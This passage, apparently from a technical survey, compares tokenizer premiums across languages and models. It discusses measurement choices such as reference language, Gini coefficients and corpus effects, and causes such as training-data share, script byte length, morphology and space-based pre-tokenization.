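The French version of NTREX-128 has 1.18 times as many characters as the English. Llama 3's tokenizer also uses 1.33 times as many tokens per character in French, so the French text takes about 1.58 times as many tokens overall, which is its premium. Mistral's tokenizer, Tekken, uses only 1.11 times as many tokens per character, for a premium of 1.31. A tokenizer that used the same number of tokens per character in both languages would still have a premium of 1.18. Serval warns that splitting the premium this way does not identify its causes, because a tokenizer can assign a single token to a longer French sequence, and that the 1.18 figure applies to these news translations, not to French in general.

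In other languages the starting point is below 1. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* estimates that if a tokenizer cut Nepali text at sensible places and gave every chunk its own token, the premium would be 0.77 to 0.80, depending on which tokenizer supplies the English count. A premium of 1 is therefore not a natural lower limit, and a tokenizer at parity may have more room to improve in Nepali than in French.

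Different translations of the same text can also produce different premiums for the same language. Câmara compared two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Declaration under one tokenizer and got 1.22 and 1.15. Câmara takes this as evidence that the result does not depend on the translation, which is reasonable if the claim is only that Portuguese needs more tokens than English. But the difference of 0.07 is larger than many gaps between languages. On NTREX-128, GPT-4o's tokenizer gives Spanish a premium of 1.26 and German 1.30, so a second translation of either could reverse their order.

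The premium also depends on the text's subject and style, more for some languages than for others. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the French premium is 1.32 on the Declaration and 1.36 on NTREX-128's news. The Arabic premium is lower than the French on the Declaration, at 1.19, but higher on the news, at 1.43. This may be partly because news contains many names, and a foreign name in Arabic script probably takes several tokens. For Yoruba, Câmara found a premium of 3.14 on the Declaration and cites a figure of 2.37 from an audit of Python tutoring material. Program code is much the same in every language, so its presence in the tutoring material may have lowered the premium.

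A second corpus is a good test only if its text is new. Somide reports a correlation of 0.9998 between results on FLORES and SIB-200 and treats the two as independently translated, but SIB-200 consists of FLORES sentences, so close agreement is expected. Somide's comparison with a separate news corpus is more informative. The correlation there was 0.998 across twelve languages, although a single extreme language such as Amharic can keep a correlation high even when the others change rank. Yoruba's fertility ratio, for instance, rose from 1.85 to 2.05.

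### When English is the wrong reference

English is a convenient reference because most tokenizers handle it best. But if a tokenizer is built around another language, using English as the reference can hide how many more tokens other languages need than that one. Petrov and colleagues calculated premiums for RoCBert relative to Chinese and got 2.60 for English and 3.10 for French. Relative to English, the French premium is 3.10 / 2.60 = 1.19. A table with English as the reference would therefore show French near parity, although both languages take more than two and a half times as many tokens as Chinese.

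This effect may partly explain Câmara's most surprising result. Tucano, which has a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has lower premiums than all six other tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. For Guarani, an Indigenous language of South America, Tucano's premium is 1.61, compared with 2.11 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Câmara concludes that the Portuguese vocabulary needs fewer tokens for these languages. But Portuguese itself has a premium of 0.64 with Tucano, which means English takes over one and a half times as many tokens as Portuguese. A high English count lowers the premiums of all other languages.

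When Portuguese is the reference instead of English, Guarani's premium is higher with Tucano (1.61 / 0.64 = 2.52) than with GPT-4o's tokenizer (2.11 / 1.15 = 1.83). For Tucano to use fewer Guarani tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer, it would have to encode Portuguese in at least 27% fewer tokens. Specialised tokenizers rarely gain that much. In Serval's tests, CroissantLLM's French–English tokenizer used only 2% fewer French tokens than GPT-4o's, and Serval's own French prototype used 13% fewer. Tucano's lower Guarani premium over English may therefore come entirely from encoding English inefficiently.

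An experiment by Serval shows that a premium can fall because English text needs more tokens. Serval trained BPE tokenizers with 50,000 tokens each on the same amount of text from the European Parliament and changed only the French share. With no French in the training text, the French premium was about 1.82. With 25% French, it fell to 1.17, mostly because French text needed fewer tokens. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut French token counts by another 2.3% but increased English ones by 3.8%, so more than half of the further drop in the premium came from the increase in English tokens. At the extreme, the premium fell to about 0.75, which Serval attributes to sacrificing English.

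The reverse also happens. Between the first and the latest version of Serval's prototype, the French premium on news rose from 1.18 to 1.20, although the tokenizer now needs fewer tokens in both languages. English had simply improved faster. Raw counts make such cases visible, as in Serval's figures for 1,000 parallel sentences from another corpus:

| Tokenizer | English tokens | French tokens | French premium |
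|---|---|---|---|
| Serval's prototype | 22,742 | 25,947 | 1.14 |
| CroissantLLM | 25,963 | 29,180 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 | 23,219 | 35,162 | 1.51 |
| Claude (current) | 36,578 | 52,059 | 1.42 |

A premium shows how evenly a tokenizer treats two languages, but not how many tokens either language takes. CroissantLLM's tokenizer is closest to parity but needs more tokens than the prototype in both languages. Claude's premium is lower than Llama 3's, but its tokenizer splits the French text into almost 50% more tokens than Llama 3's does.

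### One number for many languages

A study of 200 languages produces 200 premiums for each tokenizer, and researchers can summarize them in several ways. The corpus token count is the total number of tokens a tokenizer produces for the whole collection. It measures efficiency but not how the tokens are distributed among the languages.

The maximum-to-minimum ratio divides the highest token count among the languages compared by the lowest. It does not depend on English, but it leaves out every language between the two extremes, and adding languages to a study can never lower it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍*, reports that CLEAR found ratios between 1.5 and 5 among the 20 most used languages on the internet, and up to 17 in one model across 200 languages.

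The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes every language into account. Meister includes it in TokEval as the "Tokenizer Fairness Gini":

G = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²μ)

Here cᵢ is the cost of language i, n is the number of languages and μ is their average cost. The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. Meister recommends measuring cost as tokens per line of a parallel corpus, since every language then has the same number of lines. Measuring cost per byte would reintroduce differences in how many bytes UTF-8 uses per character in each script. Premiums give the same result as token counts, because dividing every cost by the English cost leaves G unchanged.

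CLEAR's sentence has costs of 13, 26 and 78 tokens, with an average of 39. The three differences are 13, 65 and 52, which add up to 130, or 260 with each pair in both orders. The Gini coefficient is 260 / (2 × 9 × 39) = 0.37. The measures react differently when one of the counts changes:

| | English | Malayalam | Amharic | Total tokens | Maximum / minimum | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR's sentence | 13 | 26 | 78 | 117 | 6.0 | 0.37 |
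| Amharic halved | 13 | 26 | 39 | 78 | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| Malayalam halved | 13 | 13 | 78 | 104 | 6.0 | 0.42 |
| English doubled | 26 | 26 | 78 | 130 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

Halving the Amharic count improves all three measures. Halving the Malayalam count brings Malayalam to parity with English without raising any other language's count, but the Gini coefficient gets worse because Amharic is now further from the rest. Doubling the English count helps no one, yet both measures of inequality improve and only the total gets worse.

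A Gini coefficient of 0 means equal costs, and values near 1 mean extreme inequality. Real tokenizers can score fairly low even when some languages have very high premiums. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), which proposes a different way of turning text into bytes before BPE, reports that the coefficient fell from 0.205 to 0.183 in one comparison on FLORES-200. Doubling the coefficient gives the average difference between two languages as a share of the average cost, so that difference fell from about 41% to 37%. The 95% interval for the fall in the coefficient is 0.004 to 0.038. It is based on resampling languages, not sentences, so it reflects how much the result depends on which languages the corpus includes. The coefficient gives each language the same weight, regardless of how many speakers it has.

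## How large are the differences in current tokenizers?

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues ran FLORES-200 through 17 tokenizers and calculated premiums for some 200 languages. They included two from OpenAI that serve as a baseline for judging current tokenizers: GPT-2's, from 2019, and the one that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared at the time. These are some of their premiums:

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
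| Portuguese | 1.94 | 1.48 |
| French | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.54 | 2.45 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 |
| Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 |
| Burmese | 16.89 | 11.70 |
| Odia | 13.38 | 12.48 |
| Santali | 12.86 | 12.80 |
| Shan | 18.76 | 15.05 |

With GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese came closest to parity with English, but it still took about 50% more tokens. OpenAI had doubled the vocabulary since GPT-2, which cut the premiums for Bulgarian and Vietnamese by about half but left those for Odia and Santali almost unchanged. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* later repeated the GPT-2 measurement on about half the sentences and also found a premium of about 19 for Shan.

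Gaps this large were avoidable even then. Petrov and colleagues also tested MuRIL, a model for English and 16 Indian languages. Its premiums ran from 1.01 for Nepali to 1.75 for Kashmiri, with Odia at 1.21. GPT-4's tokenizer had a premium for Odia ten times as high. But with each of the 17 tokenizers, including those that work on single characters or bytes, some language took at least four times as many tokens as another.

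### The same news in 124 translations

Serval calculated premiums in September 2026 for 124 of the news translations in NTREX-128, using six public tokenizers. Here are ten of the languages with four of the tokenizers:

| Language | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| German | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
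| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.36 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 |

The choice of tokenizer makes little difference for Wolof but a large one for Hindi, which takes more than three times as many tokens relative to English with Qwen3's tokenizer as with Gemma 3's. Mistral's Tekken has the lowest French and Arabic premiums of the six, at 1.31 and 1.30, but the highest Khmer premium, at 14.32. The highest premiums for Tibetan, Lao and Dhivehi (the language of the Maldives) are also between 10 and 14.

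French takes more tokens than English, but most languages take even more. When the 124 translations are ranked from fewest tokens to most, French places between 9th and 24th, depending on the tokenizer, and the median premium is between 1.69 and 2.15. Chinese takes fewer tokens than French with every tokenizer in the table, and fewer than English with DeepSeek's.

CLEAR's survey of about 200 languages came out in the same month. The figures IT之家 reports from it are maximum-to-minimum ratios, not premiums, but they are consistent with Serval's. CLEAR's highest ratio among the 20 most used languages is about 5, close to Hindi's premium of 4.56 with Qwen3's tokenizer. Its ratio of 17 across all the languages is also plausible, given that Khmer's premium reaches 14.32 with Tekken. The ratio and the highest premium differ whenever English is not the language that needs the fewest tokens. With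 DeepSeek's tokenizer, for example, Khmer takes 6.46 times as many tokens as English but 6.8 times as many as Chinese.

Languages with little text on the web often have high premiums even when they use the Latin alphabet. Serval compared versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in regional and overseas languages of France and found that Breton takes about 45% more tokens than French, Walloon 90% more and Tahitian 130% more. Walloon's close relation to French evidently helps it less than one might expect, though Occitan, another relative, takes only 20% more. Serval did not check that the versions match sentence by sentence and treats these figures as orders of magnitude.

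### From Hindi to Santali

The languages of India cover almost the whole range of premiums. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, tested nine public tokenizers on every Indian language in FLORES-200, which gives 25 combinations of language and script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 17 of the 25 have premiums below 2. Hindi has the lowest premium at 1.57, and several other major languages are close, including Bengali at 1.72, Marathi at 1.82 and Tamil at 1.98. The other eight vary much more, with Punjabi at 2.62, Meitei at 3.07, Odia at 5.01 and Santali at 13.72. Odia takes almost three times as many tokens as Bengali, although the two languages are related and come from neighbouring states.

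The Hindi figure changes little across texts. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, Câmara reports a premium of 1.53 on the Declaration, 1.57 on FLORES-200 and 1.61 on NTREX-128.

Other general-purpose tokenizers do worse on most of these languages. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, every language except Mizo has a premium of at least 2.8, and Odia's is 9.73. With Mistral Nemo's, the premium is between 1.76 and 3.25 for 23 of the 25 combinations but exceeds 12 for Odia and Santali. Mizo, which uses the Latin alphabet, has a premium of about 1.8 to 2.1 with all nine tokenizers.

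The tokenizer shared by Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, two models from the Indian company Sarvam AI, gives the most even results, with all 25 premiums between 1.21 and 2.50. Its premiums for Odia (1.43) and Santali (1.81) show that even the languages with the highest premiums in other tokenizers can come fairly close to parity.

An earlier model from the same company, Sarvam-1, has lower premiums for 17 of the combinations, including 1.07 for Marathi. But it needs 7.41 times as many tokens for Urdu as for English, and 11.78 times as many for Santali. It also uses 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does, and this larger English count lowers all of its premiums. Arimbur and colleagues therefore also divided each count by GPT-4o's English count. By that measure, Marathi is 1.25 with Sarvam-1 and 1.41 with Sarvam-30B, and Hindi is 1.33 with both.

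Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English, a style known as Hinglish. On 13,732 Hinglish social media posts with human English translations, GPT-4o's tokenizer has a premium of 1.28. Some of that premium arises because the posts have 8% more words than the translations.

Writing Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari used to save many tokens, but with two newer tokenizers it takes more. Arimbur and colleagues compared the two scripts on Dakshina, a collection of Wikipedia text that native speakers rewrote in Latin letters. The Latin version of a Hindi text took 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari version with GPT-4's original tokenizer, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.23 times as many with Sarvam-30B's. Dakshina's spelling is careful and its subjects are formal, so chat messages may give different results.

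### European languages by tokens per word

Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured fertility instead of the premium. The survey covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and Ukrainian, and uses the parallel sentences of SIB-200. These are averages over six tokenizers, those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3:

| Language or group | Mean fertility |
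|---|---|
| English | 1.23 |
| Romance languages | 1.46 (Spanish) to 1.92 (Romanian) |
| Other Germanic languages | 1.67 (Dutch) to 1.91 (Swedish) |
| Irish | 2.28 |
| Slavic languages | 2.25 (Polish) to 2.66 (Ukrainian) |
| Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish | 2.71 (Hungarian) to 2.99 (Finnish) |
| Baltic languages | 2.86 (Lithuanian) to 2.97 (Latvian) |
| Greek | 3.09 |
| Maltese | 3.10 |

The table does not rank these languages by cost, because they use different numbers of words for the same content. Italian has a lower fertility than German (1.67 against 1.76), but on Serval's news text its premium, averaged across the six public tokenizers, is slightly higher (1.44 against 1.42). The fertility and premium figures come from overlapping but different sets of six tokenizers, and the premiums are close, so Italian and German are best treated as equal in cost. Fertility probably overstates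 cost even more for Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, which have long words.

Greek ranks near the bottom largely because Qwen3's tokenizer uses 5.73 tokens per Greek word. The other five tokenizers average about 2.6, which would put Greek near Ukrainian. Maltese counts are more consistently high, ranging from 2.61 to 3.39 tokens per word.

Fertility also changes with the kind of text. Ovcharov tested all six tokenizers on two registers of Ukrainian, and they ranked the same on both. But Llama 4's tokenizer used 2.16 tokens per word on the SIB-200 sentences and 2.52 on Wikipedia articles, 17% more. A single measurement is therefore enough to identify the tokenizer that uses the fewest tokens for Ukrainian, but not to predict how many tokens a particular document will take.

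### African languages

Somide measured 19 African languages with 11 tokenizers in June 2026, using the 1,012 sentences in the second public part of FLORES. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the fertility ratios run from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, with a median of 1.88. Every ratio in the survey is above 1. The lowest is 1.29, for Swahili with the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older open model designed for many languages.

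Afrikaans, which is closely related to Dutch, has almost the same ratio as Hausa. Amharic and Tigrinya, both written in the Ethiopic script, have the highest ratios, at 7.36 and 6.79. The remaining languages all use the Latin alphabet and have ratios below 2.3.

FLORES does not include Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with a largely English vocabulary, so Somide measured it on a separate set of news translations. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, its fertility ratio on that set is only 1.03. Câmara reports a premium of 2.13 for the same language and tokenizer on the Declaration. The difference must come from the texts and the measures. The Declaration's Pidgin version may use many more words than the English one, or spell them in ways that look less like English. Until someone measures the premium on the news text, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many extra tokens Pidgin needs.

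### From one tokenizer generation to the next

Somide's survey includes both of OpenAI's recent tokenizers, which developers know as cl100k_base (GPT-4) and o200k_base (GPT-4o), and two generations of Meta's. The figures below are fertility ratios, so they are suitable for following one language across a row but not for ranking the languages by cost:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
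|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Swahili | 2.02 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Zulu | 2.90 | 2.26 | 2.87 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Tigrinya | 8.86 | 6.79 | 8.85 | 3.42 | 2.82 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 9.67 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.82 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer lowered the ratio for every language here except N'Ko, though Amharic and Tigrinya remained far from parity. The reduction was much larger for Indian languages. Arimbur and colleagues found that their median premium fell from 4.98 to 1.82, with Malayalam dropping from 8.94 to 1.95 and Hindi from 4.78 to 1.57. Câmara measured only small drops for Indigenous languages of South America, from 2.53 to 2.11 for Guarani and from 1.76 to 1.59 for Quechua.

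Santali's premium rose from 12.76 to 13.72, mainly because the newer tokenizer produces about 6% more tokens for the same Santali text. The two tokenizers' English counts, the baseline for the premium, differ by only about 1%.

Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and, according to Somide, trained on ten times as much multilingual text. The number of tokens per Amharic word fell from 11.9 to 3.7. The average ratio for languages written in the Latin alphabet fell much less, from 2.22 to 2.00.

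Google's Gemma 4 has the lowest Amharic ratio of the 11 tokenizers. Somide did not test an earlier Gemma, so the survey does not show how much of this is new. Llama 4 and Qwen 3 have Amharic ratios of 3.05 and 5.16, which contradicts the survey's claim that tokenizers other than Gemma 4 have ratios of 7 to 9 for Ethiopic script.

These are ratios per word, but the same data also allow a rough estimate of Gemma 4's true premium. Its tokenizer uses about a third as many tokens as GPT-4o's for the Amharic sentences and almost the same number for the English ones. GPT-4o's Amharic premium on the Declaration is 6.76, so Gemma 4's should be around 2.3 if these ratios hold for that text.

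N'Ko has barely changed because most tokenizers seem to have no useful tokens for it. Nine of the eleven produce between 10.86 and 10.87 tokens per N'Ko word. Such close agreement between unrelated vocabularies suggests that all nine split the text into single bytes. Their fertility ratios differ only because their English counts do. Somide ranks Mistral's tokenizer second for N'Ko with a ratio of 8.62 and GPT-4o's last with 8.92, although both use the same number of N'Ko tokens. Only Qwen 3's tokenizer does much better, with 7.47 tokens per word, about 31% fewer than those nine, and a ratio of 5.96.

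A few languages with extreme ratios can also decide which tokenizer looks best on average. Somide ranks the 11 tokenizers by their average ratio over the 19 languages and puts Gemma 4 first at 2.38 and GPT-4o's fifth at 2.70. But GPT-4o's tokenizer has the lower median, 1.88 compared with 2.07 for Gemma 4. It also has the lower ratio in all 16 languages that use the Latin alphabet, and Gemma 4 leads on average because of Amharic and Tigrinya. Somide advises a company that serves many African languages to choose Gemma 4. That advice is sound if Amharic or Tigrinya is among them, but GPT-4o's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili.

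Gubler's Tokka-Bench measures how tokenizers have changed since GPT-2. It runs seven tokenizers on two megabytes of web text in each of 100 languages and counts bytes per token. The texts are not translations of one another, so the results are comparable only within a language. GPT-2's tokenizer covers 1.7 bytes of Hindi per token and Gemma 3's covers 9.3, so the same Hindi text now takes less than a fifth as many tokens. Bytes per token rose 5.7-fold for Khmer but less than 10% for English, which GPT-2's tokenizer already handled well.

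Newer tokenizers have not improved equally across languages. Kimi K2's 2025 tokenizer, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the best on Chinese, but it averages 3.19 bytes per token across all the languages in Tokka-Bench. Gemma 3's tokenizer averages 4.30, and GPT-4o's, which Gubler tested through OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, averages 4.25.

### Which tokenizers the latest models use

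A new model often keeps its predecessor's tokenizer, so a measurement from 2024 can still be current. Arimbur and colleagues report that OpenAI's software library assigns GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. They also compared DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer file with those of V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash and found that only the special tokens had changed. Serval found that Mistral's Medium 3.5 and Small 4 give the same token counts as the older Mistral Nemo on all 15 texts tested.

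Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes the tokenizers of its main commercial models. Google does publish Gemma's, and Serval notes that Gemma 3 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so the Gemma 3 column in the table of premiums above also applies to Gemini 2.0. It may not apply to later Gemini models, and none of these surveys gives premiums for them.

Both companies offer services that return the number of tokens in a text without showing how the tokenizer split it. Somide left Claude and Gemini out of the main comparison because these counts are a different kind of measurement from those made with public tokenizers. That is a good reason to leave them out of an analysis of where words split, but calculating a premium requires only total token counts. In Ovcharov's check of three public tokenizers, fertilities measured online and locally differed by at most 1.8%, far less than the differences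 between most languages.

Serval used Anthropic's service to measure the tokenizer that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share. On NTREX-128 news text, this tokenizer has a premium of 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese, both within the range of the public tokenizers. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 had a French premium of about 1.57, so the newer tokenizer is closer to parity in French.

Claude's tokenizer uses far more tokens than the public tokenizers do, as it did on Serval's smaller French and English sample. The English news text takes about 84,000 tokens with Claude's tokenizer and between 52,000 and 54,000 with the public ones. The French translation takes 122,000 with Claude's, compared with about 71,000 with either GPT-4o's or Mistral's. English therefore takes more tokens with Claude's tokenizer than French does with GPT-4o's. For Chinese, Claude's premium implies about 97,000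 tokens, nearly twice as many as with DeepSeek's tokenizer.

Serval measured Claude only in English, French and Chinese, and Anthropic describes the service's results as estimates. The measurement did not include the languages with the largest differences elsewhere, such as Amharic, Odia and Santali, but anyone with access to the service could repeat it on FLORES-200.

Results for Amazon's Nova Pro, another closed model, show why one text may not be enough to compare tokenizers. Ovcharov measured its Ukrainian fertility at 2.85 on legal documents and 3.27 on the SIB-200 sentences. The other five models with figures for both texts all had lower fertility on SIB-200. Mistral Large 3, for example, had 3.06 on the legal text and 2.50 on SIB-200, so Nova Pro used fewer tokens per word than Mistral on the first but many more on the second. Nova Pro's tokenizer is not public, so Ovcharov could not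 look at the individual tokens to find out whether it really splits the two texts so differently or whether the service counts something besides the text.

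## What causes the differences?

Hindi's premium fell by two thirds between GPT-4's original tokenizer and GPT-4o's, although the language and its script stayed the same. Most of the earlier premium therefore came from the tokenizer, but the rest could have several sources. Four things can raise a language's token count: a small share of the tokenizer's training text, a script that takes many bytes per character, words built from many parts, and the pre-tokenization rule that stops merges at spaces. They often occur together, as in Amharic, which has far less text on the web than English, uses a script that takes three bytes per character, and packs several units of meaning into many of its words. To tell the causes apart, researchers need comparisons in which only one of them changes.

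### A small share of the training text

BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so a language that supplies more of the training text gets more tokens of its own. Serval's experiment with European Parliament text is direct evidence of this. Only the French share of the training text changed, and the French premium fell as that share rose.

Single words are weaker evidence. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) notes that "meeting" is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary while the Swedish "mötet" is two, "mö" and "tet", and attributes this to the Swedish word's rarity in the training text. But Swedish attaches the definite article to the end of the noun, so "mötet" means "the meeting", which also takes two tokens in English. A shortage of Swedish text may well explain why the split falls inside the noun "möte" rather than after it.

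A larger vocabulary helps a language only if some of the new tokens suit it. Somide gives average fertility ratios for Amharic, Tigrinya and N'Ko, the three languages in the survey that do not use Latin letters. Qwen 3's tokenizer averages 5.28 with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, while the tokenizer of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, averages 8.11 with 255,000. Somide credits the fall in Ethiopic-script ratios between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 to the larger vocabulary, but Meta also added multilingual text, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from each change.

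Some languages benefit from text in a related language. IT之家 reports that CLEAR gives the example of Asturian, a language of northern Spain with few speakers. Asturian is absent from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but benefits from its Latin alphabet and the archive's coverage of other Romance languages such as Italian. For example, Asturian and Spanish both spell "nación" the same way, so any token created for the word from Spanish text can also be used in Asturian.

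The account gives no token count for Asturian, and the archive may contain Asturian pages labeled as another language, because automatic detectors confuse closely related languages. Related languages also do not always help this much. Walloon, for example, has a high token count relative to French. The low premiums Câmara found for Guarani and Quechua with a Portuguese vocabulary are poor evidence of a similar benefit, because they may only reflect the tokenizer's high token count for English.

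### A script that takes many bytes

The byte premium is the number of bytes in a text divided by the number of bytes in its English translation. It depends on how many characters the language uses for the same content and how many bytes each character takes. Most Japanese characters take three bytes, but Japanese needs only 0.44 times as many characters as English, so its byte premium is about 1.3. Languages that combine three-byte characters with long spellings have much higher premiums. Arnett and colleagues list 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha and 3.94 for Shan.

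With a byte-level tokenizer, these figures set the starting point. Before any merging, every byte is a token, and each merge joins two units into one, so:

tokens = bytes − merges carried out in the text

GPT-2's tokenizer merges English text into tokens of about five bytes each (Chiu measured 5.05 characters per token, nearly all of them single bytes). If it had no useful merges for Shan, Shan text would stay at one token per byte, and its premium would be 3.94 × 5.05 = 19.9. The measured premium is 18.76, or 94% of that. For Burmese, the same calculation gives 17.7, and the measured premium is 16.89. GPT-2's tokenizer therefore uses almost one token per byte for both languages. The calculation is rough because Chiu's figure comes from Wikipedia articles and the premiums come from FLORES-200.

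Somide compares Bambara in Latin letters, which has a fertility ratio of 1.98 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, with text in the N'Ko script, which has a ratio of 8.92. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of script, because the texts are separate translations into two closely related varieties, though Somide treats both as Bambara. Written N'Ko follows a standard based mainly on Maninka, which Bambara speakers can largely understand. Differences in vocabulary and in where writers put spaces will affect the number of tokens per word, but they are unlikely to explain a ratio 4.5 times as high.

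GPT-4o's tokenizer seems to leave N'Ko text as single bytes. Each N'Ko character takes two bytes, so one merge would turn it into a single token. The script's Unicode block has 64 positions, so 64 of the 200,019 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary would be enough to cut the number of tokens in N'Ko text roughly in half.

Hindi allows a cleaner comparison, because Arimbur and colleagues had the same text in both scripts. Devanagari had a large disadvantage with GPT-4's original tokenizer but none with GPT-4o's. The script still takes three bytes per character, so the newer tokenizer must have removed the disadvantage by adding merges.

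The same objection applies to Somide's conclusion that script is the dominant cause of high ratios. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the average ratio is 1.76 for African languages in Latin letters and 7.08 for those in Ethiopic script. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, the Ethiopic average is only 2.65. When a tokenizer has too few merges for a script with many bytes per character, the text takes many more tokens, but the number of bytes matters much less once the vocabulary contains whole characters and common words.

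### Words built from many parts

BPE can store a word as one token only if that exact string is frequent. A Finnish noun has about fifteen cases in both the singular and the plural, and each form is a different string, while an English noun usually has two forms. A Finnish noun's occurrences are therefore split among more forms, and fewer of them are frequent enough to get their own token. Compounds add to the problem. In a FLORES sentence that Arnett and colleagues reproduce, "with inkjet printers" is the single Finnish word "mustesuihkutulostimilla".

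Somide finds that word structure affects token counts among African languages written in the Latin alphabet. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Zulu, Xhosa, Shona and Luganda take between 2.5 and 2.75 tokens per word, compared with 1.70 for Sesotho and 1.87 for Swahili. All six are Bantu languages, so Somide attributes the gap to how much meaning each language packs into a word, and suggests that Sesotho, Swahili and Lingala have simpler word structure.

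For Sesotho, spelling is a more likely explanation. "I love her" is one word in Zulu, "ngiyamthanda", and four in Sesotho, "ke a mo rata". Both contain the same four parts: I, a present-tense marker, her, and love. If a tokenizer made each part a token, both sentences would take four tokens, but fertility would be 4 for Zulu and 1 for Sesotho. These figures don't show how much of the Zulu premium comes from word structure. Measuring that requires token counts on parallel text, using tokenizers trained on equal amounts of text.

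### A rule that stops merges at spaces

Long words are a disadvantage when the vocabulary is small, but they can become an advantage when it is large. Most tokenizers do not merge across spaces, so they produce at least one token per word. The inkjet sentence has 43 words in English and 28 in Finnish. Those would be the minimum token counts, excluding punctuation, with a vocabulary large enough to hold every word.

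If every word in both languages were a single token, both fertilities would be 1 and the premium would equal the ratio of the word counts. French uses about 15% more words than English on FLORES-200, so its premium could not fall below about 1.15 as long as English words stay whole and no token spans more than one space-separated word. This limit doesn't apply to languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, because the tokenizer can merge several words into one token.

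### Equal training text for 97 languages

At NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Arnett and colleagues presented the most thorough attempt to separate these causes. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for a single language, so no vocabulary was split between languages. They used 300 megabytes of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes for each of the 97 languages. They left out Samoan because its training text contained large parts of FLORES, the test set.

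The number of tokens in the FLORES-200 translations still differed greatly between languages at every vocabulary size, with both BPE and unigram tokenizers. The small amount of training text is unlikely to be the reason, because on English the study's BPE tokenizers needed fewer tokens at most vocabulary sizes than those of three published models, OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM.

Because 300 megabytes of Burmese hold much less content than 300 megabytes of English, Arnett and colleagues trained a second set of tokenizers with the amount of text adjusted for each language's byte premium. The adjustment had no detectable effect on token counts (p = 0.54).

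The byte premium also mattered very little. An increase of 1 in the byte premium, roughly the difference between English and Greek, went with about 4% fewer tokens. Languages in Latin script needed more tokens than those in Cyrillic or in the less common scripts. Surveys of commercial tokenizers find the opposite. This contrast supports the view that scripts that take many bytes to encode need more tokens in commercial tokenizers mainly because those tokenizers have too few merges for them.

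To find out what did matter, Arnett and colleagues ran regressions that predicted each language's token count from one property at a time. The result, R², is the share of the variation between languages that the property accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The values for three vocabulary sizes are below, with an asterisk where the relationship is not statistically significant:

| Property | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
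|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of training and test text | 0.315 | 0.239 | 0.442 |
| Average length of the tokens used on FLORES | 0.403 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Share of spaces in the text | 0.019* | 0.157 | 0.247 |
| Text length in characters, relative to English | 0.001* | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Number of different characters | 0.130 | 0.034* | 0.061 |
| Byte premium | 0.024* | 0.030* | 0.043 |

Spaces have no clear effect at the smallest of these vocabulary sizes but account for a quarter of the variation at the largest. This fits the idea that the ban on merging across spaces sets a lower limit on the token count, because small vocabularies split so many words that few languages come near the limit. The number of different characters matters most when the vocabulary is small, probably because single Chinese and Japanese characters take up much of it.

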